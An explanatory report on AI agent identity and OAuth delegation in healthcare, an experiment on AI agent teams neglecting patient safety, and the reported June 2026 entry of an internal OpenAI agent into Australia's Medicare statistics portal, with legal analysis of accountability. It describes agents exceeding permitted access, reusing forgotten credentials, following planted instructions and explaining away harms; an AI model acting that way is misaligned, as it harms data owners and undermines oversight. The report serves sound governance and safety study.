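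The Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI agents to tools and data, mainly uses OAuth for authorisation, according to the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). A hospital that buys an AI agent today may therefore already have most of the technology needed to authorise the agent's access to data.

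### Borrowing the clerk's identity

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post, says that individuals and employees commonly skip all this and give the AI agent their own password, and warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. The post singles out the sharing of health information as an area where an organisation has to be able to prove who did what.

An AI agent can also act under someone else's identity through OAuth itself. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for trading one token for another, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. When software impersonates a clerk, the record system can't distinguish it from the clerk, so the log will show the clerk opening the files. Impersonation doesn't always mean broad access, because the token may still be limited in scope or good for a single use.

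Under delegation, the software keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for the clerk. The specification describes such software as "in a sense" an agent for the user, but that phrase explains a data format and doesn't make the software a legal agent.

NIST wants each AI agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. HIPAA's rule on identifying users doesn't clearly require this. Even an agent with its own credentials can ask its user for more information mid-task, and NIST points out that the agent could use this feature to ask for the user's password. The Model Context Protocol warns developers not to request sensitive information that way.

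Patients' own AI agents are harder to identify. The hospital controls neither the software nor its credentials, and may not notice the software at all if the patient has shared her password. According to NIST, work on credentials that would tie a consumer's AI agent to its user is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues propose a project that would focus on AI agents inside organisations and initially leave out external ones from untrusted sources. Vendors' AI agents may well have standard identities long before patients' do.

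### A token that names the clerk and both AI agents

In the running example, call the vendor's AI agent "archive-agent" and its sub-agent "format-agent". The sub-agent needs to read some scans. It sends the authorisation server the token that archive-agent received for the clerk's job, along with a second token that establishes its own identity. It also names the system it wants to use and the permission it needs. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with contents like these:

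```
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://records.hospital.example",
  "sub": "clerk@hospital.example",
  "scope": "read-scans",
  "exp": 1796400060,
  "act": {
    "sub": "format-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "archive-agent" }
  }
}
```

The "iss" line identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" (audience) identifies the system that should accept it. The first "sub" (subject) is the clerk, on whose behalf the software is acting. The "exp" line gives the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer "act" (actor) is the software now using the token, and the "act" nested inside it is the software that acted before it. A third AI agent would add another nested "act".

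The sub-agent has to send both tokens. If it sends only the one issued for the clerk's job, the exchange can produce impersonation but not delegation, and the new token won't name format-agent as the actor. Even if it sends both, the server's operator decides whether the new token names everyone.

The nested names can help an investigator but do not control access. The specification requires the record system to base its access decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as "informational only". A hospital that distrusted archive-agent therefore couldn't use the nested name to refuse archive-agent's sub-agents, and would have to stop the authorisation server from issuing the token.

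It is also uncertain how far an investigator can trust the chain. A draft from the IETF (2026), which publishes the OAuth standards, notes that the 'act' field has no standard method for preserving and checking a chain across several exchanges. If one server in the middle drops a name, the next may be unable to detect the omission. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to do this. Some show every recipient the whole chain, while others show only part of it or only the current actor. A hospital investigating a leak would want the whole chain, but a vendor might not want each supplier to learn the names of the others.

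Existing standards also don't classify actors consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format that would. Until something like it is in use, a hospital reading another company's token may not know whether the name "format-agent" refers to an AI agent, an ordinary program or a person. All three documents are drafts, so a hospital can't assume that its vendor's software follows any of them.

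### Narrower access at each hand-off

A sub-agent that formats scans needs less access than the AI agent running the whole archive job. Token exchange allows requests for narrower access, but the request and the server's policy determine whether the new token is actually narrower.

An AI agent can get more access than it needs when it requests one token for several systems. Under the specification, the token covers every requested permission at every requested system. Suppose archive-agent needs to read from the record system and write to the archive. If it requests "read" and "write" for both systems in one token, it also gets permission to change the original medical records. Requesting a separate token for each system would avoid this.

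Ibrahim and Li think most of this information should not be kept in tokens, because a token's contents stay the same after the server issues it. They propose keeping an up-to-date map of who has delegated what to whom and checking it at every request. An AI agent can open a file only if a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open that file and it has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the file belongs. The clerk's delegation might cover last year's discharges, expire at six o'clock and work only inside the hospital's network. The scheme can also require several people to approve a delegation together.

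It can limit how many times access is passed on. With a limit of zero, the first AI agent can't pass on its access at all. With a limit of one, archive-agent could start format-agent and give it access, but format-agent couldn't pass that access to a third AI agent. This wouldn't have prevented the upload in the running example, because the conversion website never needed access to the record system. The sub-agent uploaded the files to it.

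A live map helps most when access is cancelled. With token exchange, cancelling the first token does not automatically cancel the tokens that software obtained with it. Suppose format-agent gets a one-hour token and the hospital cancels archive-agent's token a minute later. Unless the hospital's system passes the cancellation on, format-agent can keep reading files for another 59 minutes. If its tokens lasted one minute, it would soon have to request another, and the server would refuse. In Ibrahim and Li's scheme, removing the clerk's delegation to archive-agent cuts off format-agent at its next request, provided no other chain supports its access.

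They prove that, under stated conditions, no AI agent gets access without a person's permission behind it. They also tested the scheme's speed on invented data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships. The scheme was fast enough for a hospital to use. The median check took less than seven milliseconds, though in the largest tests the average check took a little over twice as long as in the same system without AI agents, because some checks were much slower than the rest.

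The larger difficulty is deciding which permissions count as narrower. Reading one patient's whole file and reading every patient's address are different permissions, and neither contains the other. Ibrahim and Li leave this ordering to whoever writes the rules for a particular field. Their guarantee also depends on every access attempt passing through a checkpoint. In their example, an AI agent reads a document with a hidden instruction to publish a company's code. The instruction fails because the agent has no permission to access the code. If the instruction had been to send the document itself to a stranger, the outcome would depend on whether the sending tool also had a checkpoint.

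NIST is working on the same problems using existing standards. In its August post, it recommends short-lived tokens that work at only one service. It also points to an OAuth extension for more detailed permissions and a proposed format, Transaction Tokens, that would help narrow access along a chain of calls. NIST warns that an AI agent with a strictly limited token may find a forgotten password and use that instead. A hospital therefore has to remove old credentials from its configuration files and logs, where people often leave them.

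Some basic questions are still open. Booth and colleagues ask how an organisation can give an AI agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and who may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. The hospital might let a clerk see appointment times and pharmacy orders separately, for instance, but not a combined list that reveals who is being treated for HIV. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper by Booth and colleagues received over 600 formal responses. NIST plans a practice guide with worked examples, and in October it continued its series of posts with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

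### The archive job in two systems

Suppose first that the hospital has none of these features. The clerk connects the vendor's AI agent with her own login, which opens every file in the hospital and stays valid for a month. Archive-agent passes the login to format-agent. The record system's log shows the clerk opening 620 files in a few minutes. That speed suggests software, but the log doesn't identify which software. Format-agent then uploads everything to the conversion website. Because the website doesn't require a hospital credential, the upload leaves no trace in the record system or on the authorisation server.

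Suppose that both AI agents have their own identities and exchange tokens for each step. Archive-agent can read only the 620 files. Format-agent gets a one-minute token for 90 people's scans, which the usual tools can't open. The hospital's log lists both AI agents and the clerk. If format-agent still uploads what it has, it exposes 90 people's scans instead of 620 people's complete files.

That improvement disappears if archive-agent copies all 620 files into a folder that both agents share. Format-agent can then read the files without going through the record system, so its narrow token no longer limits which of them it can read. The vendor has to build the system so that each sub-agent retrieves its own files from the record system.

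To prevent the upload, the vendor would need to check traffic before it leaves. It could route all outgoing traffic through a gateway that requires a token for each destination. Format-agent would then have to request a token naming the conversion website. The authorisation server wouldn't recognise the website and could refuse the request, using OAuth's error code for an unacceptable destination. The refusal would also give the vendor a same-day record of what the sub-agent had tried to do.

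| Question after the upload | Clerk's shared login | Separate identities and exchanged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access opened the files? | The clerk's | Archive-agent's and format-agent's, on the clerk's behalf |
| What could the sub-agent read? | Everything the clerk could | The scans of 90 people, for one minute |
| Where did the files go? | The hospital's logs don't show it | The gateway's log shows it, if there is a gateway |
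| Did anyone intend the upload? | Unknown | Unknown without the prompts and instructions |
| Did the recipient have a contract? | Unknown | Unknown |

Several organisations each hold part of the evidence. The hospital can use its record system to prove which files left the system and under whose token. The authorisation server's records can prove what access each AI agent requested and received. The instructions to format-agent and the call to the website are probably only in the vendor's logs.

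The vendor also has an interest in what its logs show. Booth and colleagues ask how AI agents can keep tamper-proof, verifiable records of their actions and intentions. For actions, a gateway that the agent can't modify works fairly well. Intentions are harder to record, because a model's stated reason for an upload is only more text it produced. An investigator should trust the record of where the data went more than the model's explanation.

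### Why a stolen token looks like normal work

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. If a thief copies format-agent's token and uses it within its one-minute lifetime, the record system receives a valid token, issued by the right server with the right scope. Its log will name format-agent, archive-agent and the clerk, although none of them made the request, and this chain of names can make the false record more convincing.

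In their guidance, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies raise a similar concern about AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Enterprise Security Tech reports that such an agent could copy sensitive data out of an organisation while appearing legitimate in the organisation's audit logs. The agent named in the logs would have made the request, but on the attacker's instructions.

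Investigators can sometimes tell these cases apart by comparing logs. If the hospital's record system shows 620 requests from format-agent and the vendor's log shows none, somebody probably used the token elsewhere. If both logs show the requests, the vendor's software made them, and the investigator has to look in the files and prompts for a planted instruction. Under HIPAA, whether anyone disclosed the files can depend on which of these happened.

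NIST recommends binding a token to a secret key that only the right software holds, so that a thief who copies the token alone can't use it. Binding doesn't protect against a planted instruction, because the software that follows the instruction has the key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. The guidelines are written for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but a hospital could reasonably ask its vendor to follow them.

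### What a valid token leaves open

Even a token that nobody has stolen proves only that a server permitted certain access. The scope "read-scans" is the same whether format-agent reads the scans to convert them or the vendor keeps them to train a product. HIPAA, FERPA and the GDPR all distinguish sharply between these two purposes.

A token doesn't show that a contract existed either. The authorisation server would still issue a token to the model provider's software if the vendor had never signed a business associate contract with that provider. Under the GDPR, a technician's adding a new company to the server's list of accepted destinations doesn't count as the hospital's authorisation for a new sub-processor.

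The terms of Ibrahim and Li's "contractual" delegations are conditions that a computer can check, such as an expiry time or a location. The word "contractual" could cause confusion here because they borrow the idea from contract law, where one party hands its duties to another and a third party is entitled to the performance. An AI agent that meets their conditions hasn't promised anything, and a patient whose scans leak can't sue it for breaking the terms.

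A hospital could add fields for the purpose and the contract number. These fields would be useful because a server could then refuse any recipient without a contract on file, and an auditor could find the document quickly. But the contract number would show only that someone had typed it in. The contract might have expired, or might cover billing but not archiving, so somebody would still have to read it.

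### Whether anyone checks the whole job

A record can also name everyone in the chain when none of them was watching for trouble. Archive-agent might leave the choice of tools to format-agent, while format-agent treats privacy as outside its task. Human organisations have the same problem, and there is now some experimental evidence about it in teams of AI agents.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiments, a team had an AI project manager and eight AI programmers. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message one another.

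One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. No software could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 people, and even perfect choices would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model to see which goal the models would give up.

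With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single AI agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A hospital therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one AI agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

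To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and check whether any AI agent had tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than a single agent did, and some agents that noticed a problem explained it away or left it to others. Across the models, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but on the news recommendation task they consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

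Several obvious remedies did not work reliably. The researchers had AI agents review each other's work, told the reviewers to look for safety problems, and gave the team a group chat. The chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap.

Making one programmer the safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change anyone's files. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a safety requirements document that the manager wrote before the work began. With every model, this arrangement brought teams back to the level of a single AI agent on the sepsis task. On news recommendations, it brought them within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. A similar combination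 also worked best for writing consulting proposals, a third set of tasks in which the researchers looked most closely at Opus 4.1.

None of these tasks measured leaks of personal data, and all the models came from one company. The researchers also built the tasks to force a choice between safety and business goals, whereas the archive job could have been finished safely by setting a few scans aside. Still, the running example divides the work in the same way. A vendor that adds "protect patient data" to every AI agent's instructions is using roughly the remedy that failed in the sepsis experiment. It would do better to have one AI agent check where files go and give it the power to stop an upload.

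That AI agent couldn't answer to the hospital or to a regulator, so the vendor would also need to put a person in charge of it. The person needn't approve every step. NIST mentions "flight plans" as one alternative, in which a person approves a set of actions in advance. For the archive job, the plan could list the four file converters the hospital has already accepted. The gateway would block any attempt to reach another destination, and the safety lead would report the attempt to the person in charge.

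## The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The AI agents discussed so far all got in through an opening that an institution or user had given them, even if it was only an old calendar invitation. In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI reached non-public files on an Australian government website without anyone's permission. OpenAI had no contact with the agency that runs the site and no legal role in handling its data, so the agency had to rely on the general law, which currently requires very little of a company in that position.

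### What the AI agent reached

Medicare is Australia's universal health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that administers it, runs a statistics portal where researchers look up aggregate figures.

On 23 November 2026 the minister for government services tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, sets out a timeline based on them. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public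 data. Some accounts say 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company "found no evidence" that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to get back in.

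That finding comes from OpenAI's own review, and a lack of evidence is not proof. But the government also found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) describes the portal as unrelated to the systems that hold those records. Patient information therefore probably did not leak.

### How the agency found out

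OpenAI didn't notice the entry when it happened. In July its AI agents attacked several platforms during capability tests, and the company began to review its models' recent "misaligned" activity, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. The review covered billions of test and training runs.

| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The AI agent enters the portal | 0 |
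| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the entry by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the incident | 97 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email was sent.

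The government caused part of that delay. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but had not designed them to recognise a novel incident like this one. It also called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. The second criticism is fair, because an email to a public inbox about a vulnerability looks much like any other tip, and OpenAI was reporting that its own software had already entered the portal.

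### Why none of the delegated roles fits

Every delegated role, from business associate to Ontario's statutory agent, requires the outsider to be working for the institution. Services Australia hadn't asked OpenAI to do any work for it. The agency let the public look up statistics on the portal, but that permission didn't make visitors its suppliers or cover the internal files.

OpenAI's lack of a formal role matters because the duty to report a breach usually comes with one. If Services Australia had been a hospital and OpenAI its business associate or processor, HIPAA or the GDPR would have required OpenAI to tell it about a breach of patient records. A company that an institution has vetted and hired can therefore have more duties to that institution than a company whose software enters its systems without permission.

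The GDPR reduces this problem somewhat, because a company can become a controller without anyone's permission. If an AI agent took patients' records in Europe during its maker's own research project, the maker would probably be the controller of the copies. But the GDPR covers only personal data, and the Medicare agent apparently took none.

The responsible company is unusually easy to identify here because OpenAI set the task, ran the AI agent and supplied the model. In the running example, three organisations divide those jobs. The remaining difficulty is working out what the law required of OpenAI.

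### Whether OpenAI had to report the entry

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 includes a notifiable data breaches scheme. If someone gains unauthorised access to personal information that an organisation holds, and the access is likely to cause serious harm to the people concerned, the organisation must notify those people and the Information Commissioner. If it only suspects such a breach, it must take all reasonable steps to finish assessing it within 30 days.

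On the known facts, the scheme required no notice from anybody. Program files, settings and aggregate statistics are not personal information.

If, however, the AI agent had copied 620 patients' Medicare claims, Services Australia would have had to notify the patients, because it held the claims. Its 30 days for an assessment would have started only once it had grounds to suspect a breach, which would have been when it saw the email, 84 days after the agent entered the portal.

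OpenAI would have held a copy of the claims. If the Privacy Act applied to OpenAI, it would have had to take reasonable steps to protect that copy from misuse and unauthorised access. But the scheme puts the duty to notify on the organisation whose information was accessed, and does not mention whoever accessed it. A company normally decides which of its own staff may open its files, so it would be a stretch to argue that OpenAI employees committed a further unauthorised access each time they opened the copy. OpenAI would more clearly have owed notice if an outsider had stolen the copy.

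*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore about similar incidents in July, advises organisations that suspect an AI provider of compromising their systems to notify the provider immediately and ask for details. It also suggests using contractual rights, such as security audits. The advice is sensible for a customer, but Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI and began investigating only after OpenAI wrote to it.

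Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, has complained that AI companies calling for new rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that she considers existing cybersecurity frameworks directly relevant to these firms. She is right about the information that companies hold. But the notification scheme has a gap when a company's software enters someone else's system, because the company may be the only one that knows about it.

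Stone argues that OpenAI was responsible for telling the government once it found out. This is hard to dispute as a matter of decent conduct, but a duty to do so is difficult to find in the Privacy Act.

### Whether the entry was a crime

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. A prosecutor could probably prove that OpenAI caused the access, since the Code requires only that a person's conduct substantially contributed to it. OpenAI built the model, set the task and let the AI agent use the internet.

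The prosecutor must also prove that the defendant intended the access and knew that it was unauthorised. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". Software can't intend anything, so the person or company that deployed it must have had the intention. Hattie thinks this will be very difficult to prove when an AI agent does something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. He did not say whether OpenAI had committed an offence.

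A separate offence covers unauthorised modification of data, and the agent created a test file. That offence requires knowledge that the modification was unauthorised, and at least recklessness about whether it would impair the data or access to it. The case for this offence is weak because the agent created only one small file, which impaired nothing.

The Code's rules on corporate intention give a prosecutor a better argument. A court can attribute intention to a company that expressly or tacitly permitted an offence, and one way to prove permission is to show that the company's culture tolerated breaking the law or failed to require compliance. The prosecutor could point out that OpenAI ran an AI agent without the usual safeguards, gave it access to the internet, and took 54 days to discover what it had done.

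Some Australian experts think the incident should be prosecuted. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that OpenAI could have prevented it by disconnecting the computer from the internet, and that its officers should be held accountable. Dana McKay of RMIT University called the word "misaligned" a bit disingenuous because "the models are programmed to overcome obstacles".

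McKay's point is more damaging because it suggests that OpenAI trained its models to behave in roughly this way. But training a model to persist is different from permitting it to break into computers. The corporate culture rule also refers to a company permitting "the commission of the offence", and OpenAI could reply that nobody committed one, because no employee meant the AI agent to enter the portal. Even if a rule stopped companies from blaming their software's autonomy, the prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

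What OpenAI learned in August cannot show that it intended what happened in June, but it could matter in a later case. Under the Code, a person also intends a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. OpenAI has now notified dozens of third parties about its models' adverse activity, so it would find it harder to describe another entry as a surprise. Knowing only that another entry might happen would still not meet the Code's test.

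Patients would have had a civil claim only if the AI agent had reached their information. Australia has a new tort that lets people sue over serious invasions of privacy. Sparke Helmore warns that an individual may be unable to get evidence of what an AI company did and that it was reckless. A court can order the company to hand over documents, but a patient would first have to find out which company to sue.

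### How the government and OpenAI described it

When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the entry on 24 September, he treated it as OpenAI's responsibility. He said that he had expressed "Australia's extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He also complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police.

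OpenAI accepted that the agent was its own but said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI. He said staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, but that in retrospect telling government officials directly would have been more appropriate. He also said OpenAI had made its incident reporting immediate and was introducing an "immediate intervention" system for cases where it finds that its agents are capable of unauthorised actions.

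They disagree little about the facts. OpenAI's lack of intent is a plausible answer to a criminal charge, but it doesn't excuse the 29 days between recording the entry and sending the email, because people at the company were making the decisions during that time. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, describes the model as having hacked the system "of its own volition". That phrase conveys how odd the event was, but it doesn't help decide who should answer for it.

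On 10 November the government released the 18 recommendations of its rapid review and said it had accepted all of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. He did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

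The government plans to put mandatory protections into its AI standards legislation, which it expects in 2027. A new regulator could penalise AI companies that breach their safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to report incidents to the government quickly. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* adds that companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development as well as after release. Covering development matters because the Medicare agent was internal, and a law limited to products on sale would not have applied to it.

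The review also suggested that the government consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if an AI model engaged in harmful conduct and the company that developed it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

Such an offence would avoid most of the difficulty about intent. In the Medicare case, a court would ask whether it was reasonable to run that AI agent, with that much freedom, without watching what it did. Michael Duffy of Monash University expects that it would be hard to prove fault and to work out whether a harm was foreseeable. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties would be more useful, and compares them to workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard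 for safety can lead to criminal charges. His approach seems better suited to an incident with minor effects, for which a criminal trial would be slow and perhaps excessive.

### Who could have known it was OpenAI

Services Australia learned whose AI agent had entered its portal because OpenAI searched its own records and reported itself. The agency had not issued the agent an access token, so it had no record of names linking the agent to a user or a company. Its logs might have contained a network address, but an address can identify only a cloud host with thousands of customers.

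Outsiders sometimes identify an AI agent's operator. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes a New York Times report, attributed to researchers and government officials, of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's AI hacked or tried to hack government and university websites. But an institution can't count on outsiders noticing, and the rapid review acknowledges that AI developers have the clearest view of how their models behave.

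This gives companies a reason not to look through their logs. OpenAI's review led to a public apology, calls for prosecution and a parliamentary hearing, which a company that never looked might have avoided. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time. That would penalise a company that finds an incident and stays silent, but it would do less about one that doesn't look. If Australia had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of documenting the entry on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. That would still have been 57 days after the AI agent got in, because OpenAI took 54 days to record the entry. To shorten those 54 days, the new law would have to require companies to monitor their AI agents while they are running.

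## Proposals to attribute an AI agent's acts to a person or company

OpenAI accepted that the AI agent in the Medicare portal was its own, but Australian experts disagreed about how to hold the company accountable. In the running example, it isn't even clear whose agent it is, because the clerk set the task, the vendor ran the software, and the model provider's computers produced every step.

Lawyers, legislators and engineers have proposed several ways to attribute an AI agent's acts to a person or company. The proposals would treat the AI agent as its user's instrument, borrow the rules for legal agents, forbid companies to blame the software, or attach legal authority to the AI agent in a form that computers can check. Each helps with some of the questions about control, onward delegation and breach attribution but leaves others open.

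### The AI agent as its user's instrument

In American agency law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency currently treats computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, compares a program that enters into transactions to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. A program cannot be a principal or a legal agent because it cannot hold rights or owe duties.

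If the program malfunctions, even in a way neither its designer nor its user expected, the user is in the same legal position as someone whose fax machine malfunctions. An employer can often escape liability when an employee abandons the job for a "frolic" of his own, but DeMott rejects the comparison between such an employee and software. On that view, the vendor couldn't argue that its AI agent was no longer acting on its behalf when the sub-agent picked the conversion website.

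The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that almost every US state has adopted, defines the confusing term "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The act's official commentary describes an electronic agent as a machine and a tool of its user. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody has read the terms. If the sub-agent clicked "accept" on the conversion website, the vendor may have agreed to let the company keep the files. That agreement would not make the upload lawful, but it could make the files harder to get back.

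The main advantage of the instrument rule is that it attributes every act to someone who can sign a contract and pay a penalty. HIPAA, FERPA and the GDPR also assume that there is such a person or company. The rule doesn't make the user automatically liable for damages, since people whose machines break are often liable only if they were careless.

The rule that attributes an AI agent's acts to a person or company depends on software having no rights or duties of its own, and that hasn't changed. One objection is that the rule relies on an outdated description of AI agents. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that legal scholars used to describe them as programmed machines that simply respond to their programming. That is no longer accurate, because AI agents can already deceive people and strategically withhold information. But these abilities don't give them rights or duties.

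The word "user" is harder to apply. A typewriter usually has one user at a time, but the clerk, the hospital, the vendor and perhaps the model provider all use the AI agent in some sense. When the Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, it treated the customer as the one who had accessed Amazon. The same reasoning could make the hospital responsible for an upload that only the vendor was able to block.

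Once a court has decided who the user is, the instrument rule attributes the breach to that user. The rule also covers onward delegation. Because a tool can't delegate, the vendor is treated as having sent the files to the conversion company itself, and it needed the same permission as if an employee had sent them. But the rule assumes that the user controls the agent. And because a tool can't have knowledge, the notification period doesn't begin until a person discovers the breach or should have discovered it.

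### Agency law by analogy

Kolt borrows from agency law without arguing that it applies directly to software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also reject applying it directly. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for technical ways to meet them.

A legal agent has authority to do what he or she reasonably believes the principal wants, and may have to ask when in doubt. In Riedl and Desai's courier example, if the principal allows up to $100 and the legal agent spends $150 without authority, the legal agent owes the principal the extra $50.

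For the upload, a court would ask whether a reasonable records clerk could have thought that the hospital wanted 620 people's files on an unknown website. No reasonable clerk could have thought so, and one who was in doubt would have asked. The test has the considerable advantage that a court could use it without deciding what the model "believed".

Authority also matters to outsiders. In a case that DeMott describes, a man ordered railcars using an email address at a company where he held no formal position, and his check for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller couldn't recover from the company, because an email address alone didn't make it reasonable to believe that he could buy railcars on its behalf. By analogy, the conversion company couldn't hold the hospital to its terms merely because the files carried the hospital's name. The instrument rule is harsher, since it treats whatever the program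 did as the user's own act, regardless of authority.

#### Subagents and imputed knowledge

Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the work, so a software sub-agent isn't one. The legal agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. As Kolt explains, a legal agent can normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has said or done something that reasonably signals consent. The exception is for emergencies and other unforeseen circumstances, when the legal agent can't reach the principal and has to act to protect the principal's interests.

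The rule fits the running example well. The hospital arguably consents to the vendor's software starting a sub-agent when it buys a product that advertises them. But it has not indicated that the software may use an unknown company on the open web. An old scan that won't open is not much of an emergency, and the software could have set it aside and asked. The vendor would therefore have exceeded its authority and would be responsible to the hospital for what the conversion company did with the files.

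The analogy would add little to the GDPR's stricter rule on sub-processors, but more to HIPAA, which doesn't require the hospital's consent to subcontractors.

Kolt also asks whether a sub-agent should report only to the AI agent that started it or also to the human principal. None of the privacy laws addresses this question. If format-agent had notified the hospital of every new recipient, the hospital could have learned of the upload the same day.

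The rule that imputes a legal agent's knowledge to the principal is harder to apply to software. The Restatement generally imputes knowledge of facts that are material to the legal agent's duties, unless the legal agent acts against the principal. Suppose again that a log recorded the upload 20 days before anybody at the vendor noticed. If the law imputed software's "knowledge" in the same way, the vendor would be treated as having discovered the breach on the day of the log entry, whether or not a diligent employee would have read the log.

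That would encourage companies to read their logs. It would also treat a company as knowing every line, including the millions that no person could read. And Kolt notes that how to find out what an AI agent "knows" is still an open scientific question. HIPAA's standard of reasonable diligence seems a better compromise, because it depends on what people should have noticed.

#### Software that can't consent or be loyal

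Software can't consent to a principal's control or owe the principal loyalty. The duty of loyalty matters because it bars a legal agent from exploiting whatever the principal forgot to forbid.

For AI agents, the conflict of interest usually lies with the company behind the software. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A records agent could likewise send scans to its vendor's business partner when a safer converter was available. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that giving the software its own money, so that it had something to lose, would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent.

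The missing loyalty may also matter less than it seems. Kolt observes that human agents tend to cause harm because of their motives, while AI agents often do so because they aren't competent at an unfamiliar task. The sub-agent had nothing to gain from the conversion company and was trying to finish the archive, but did it badly.

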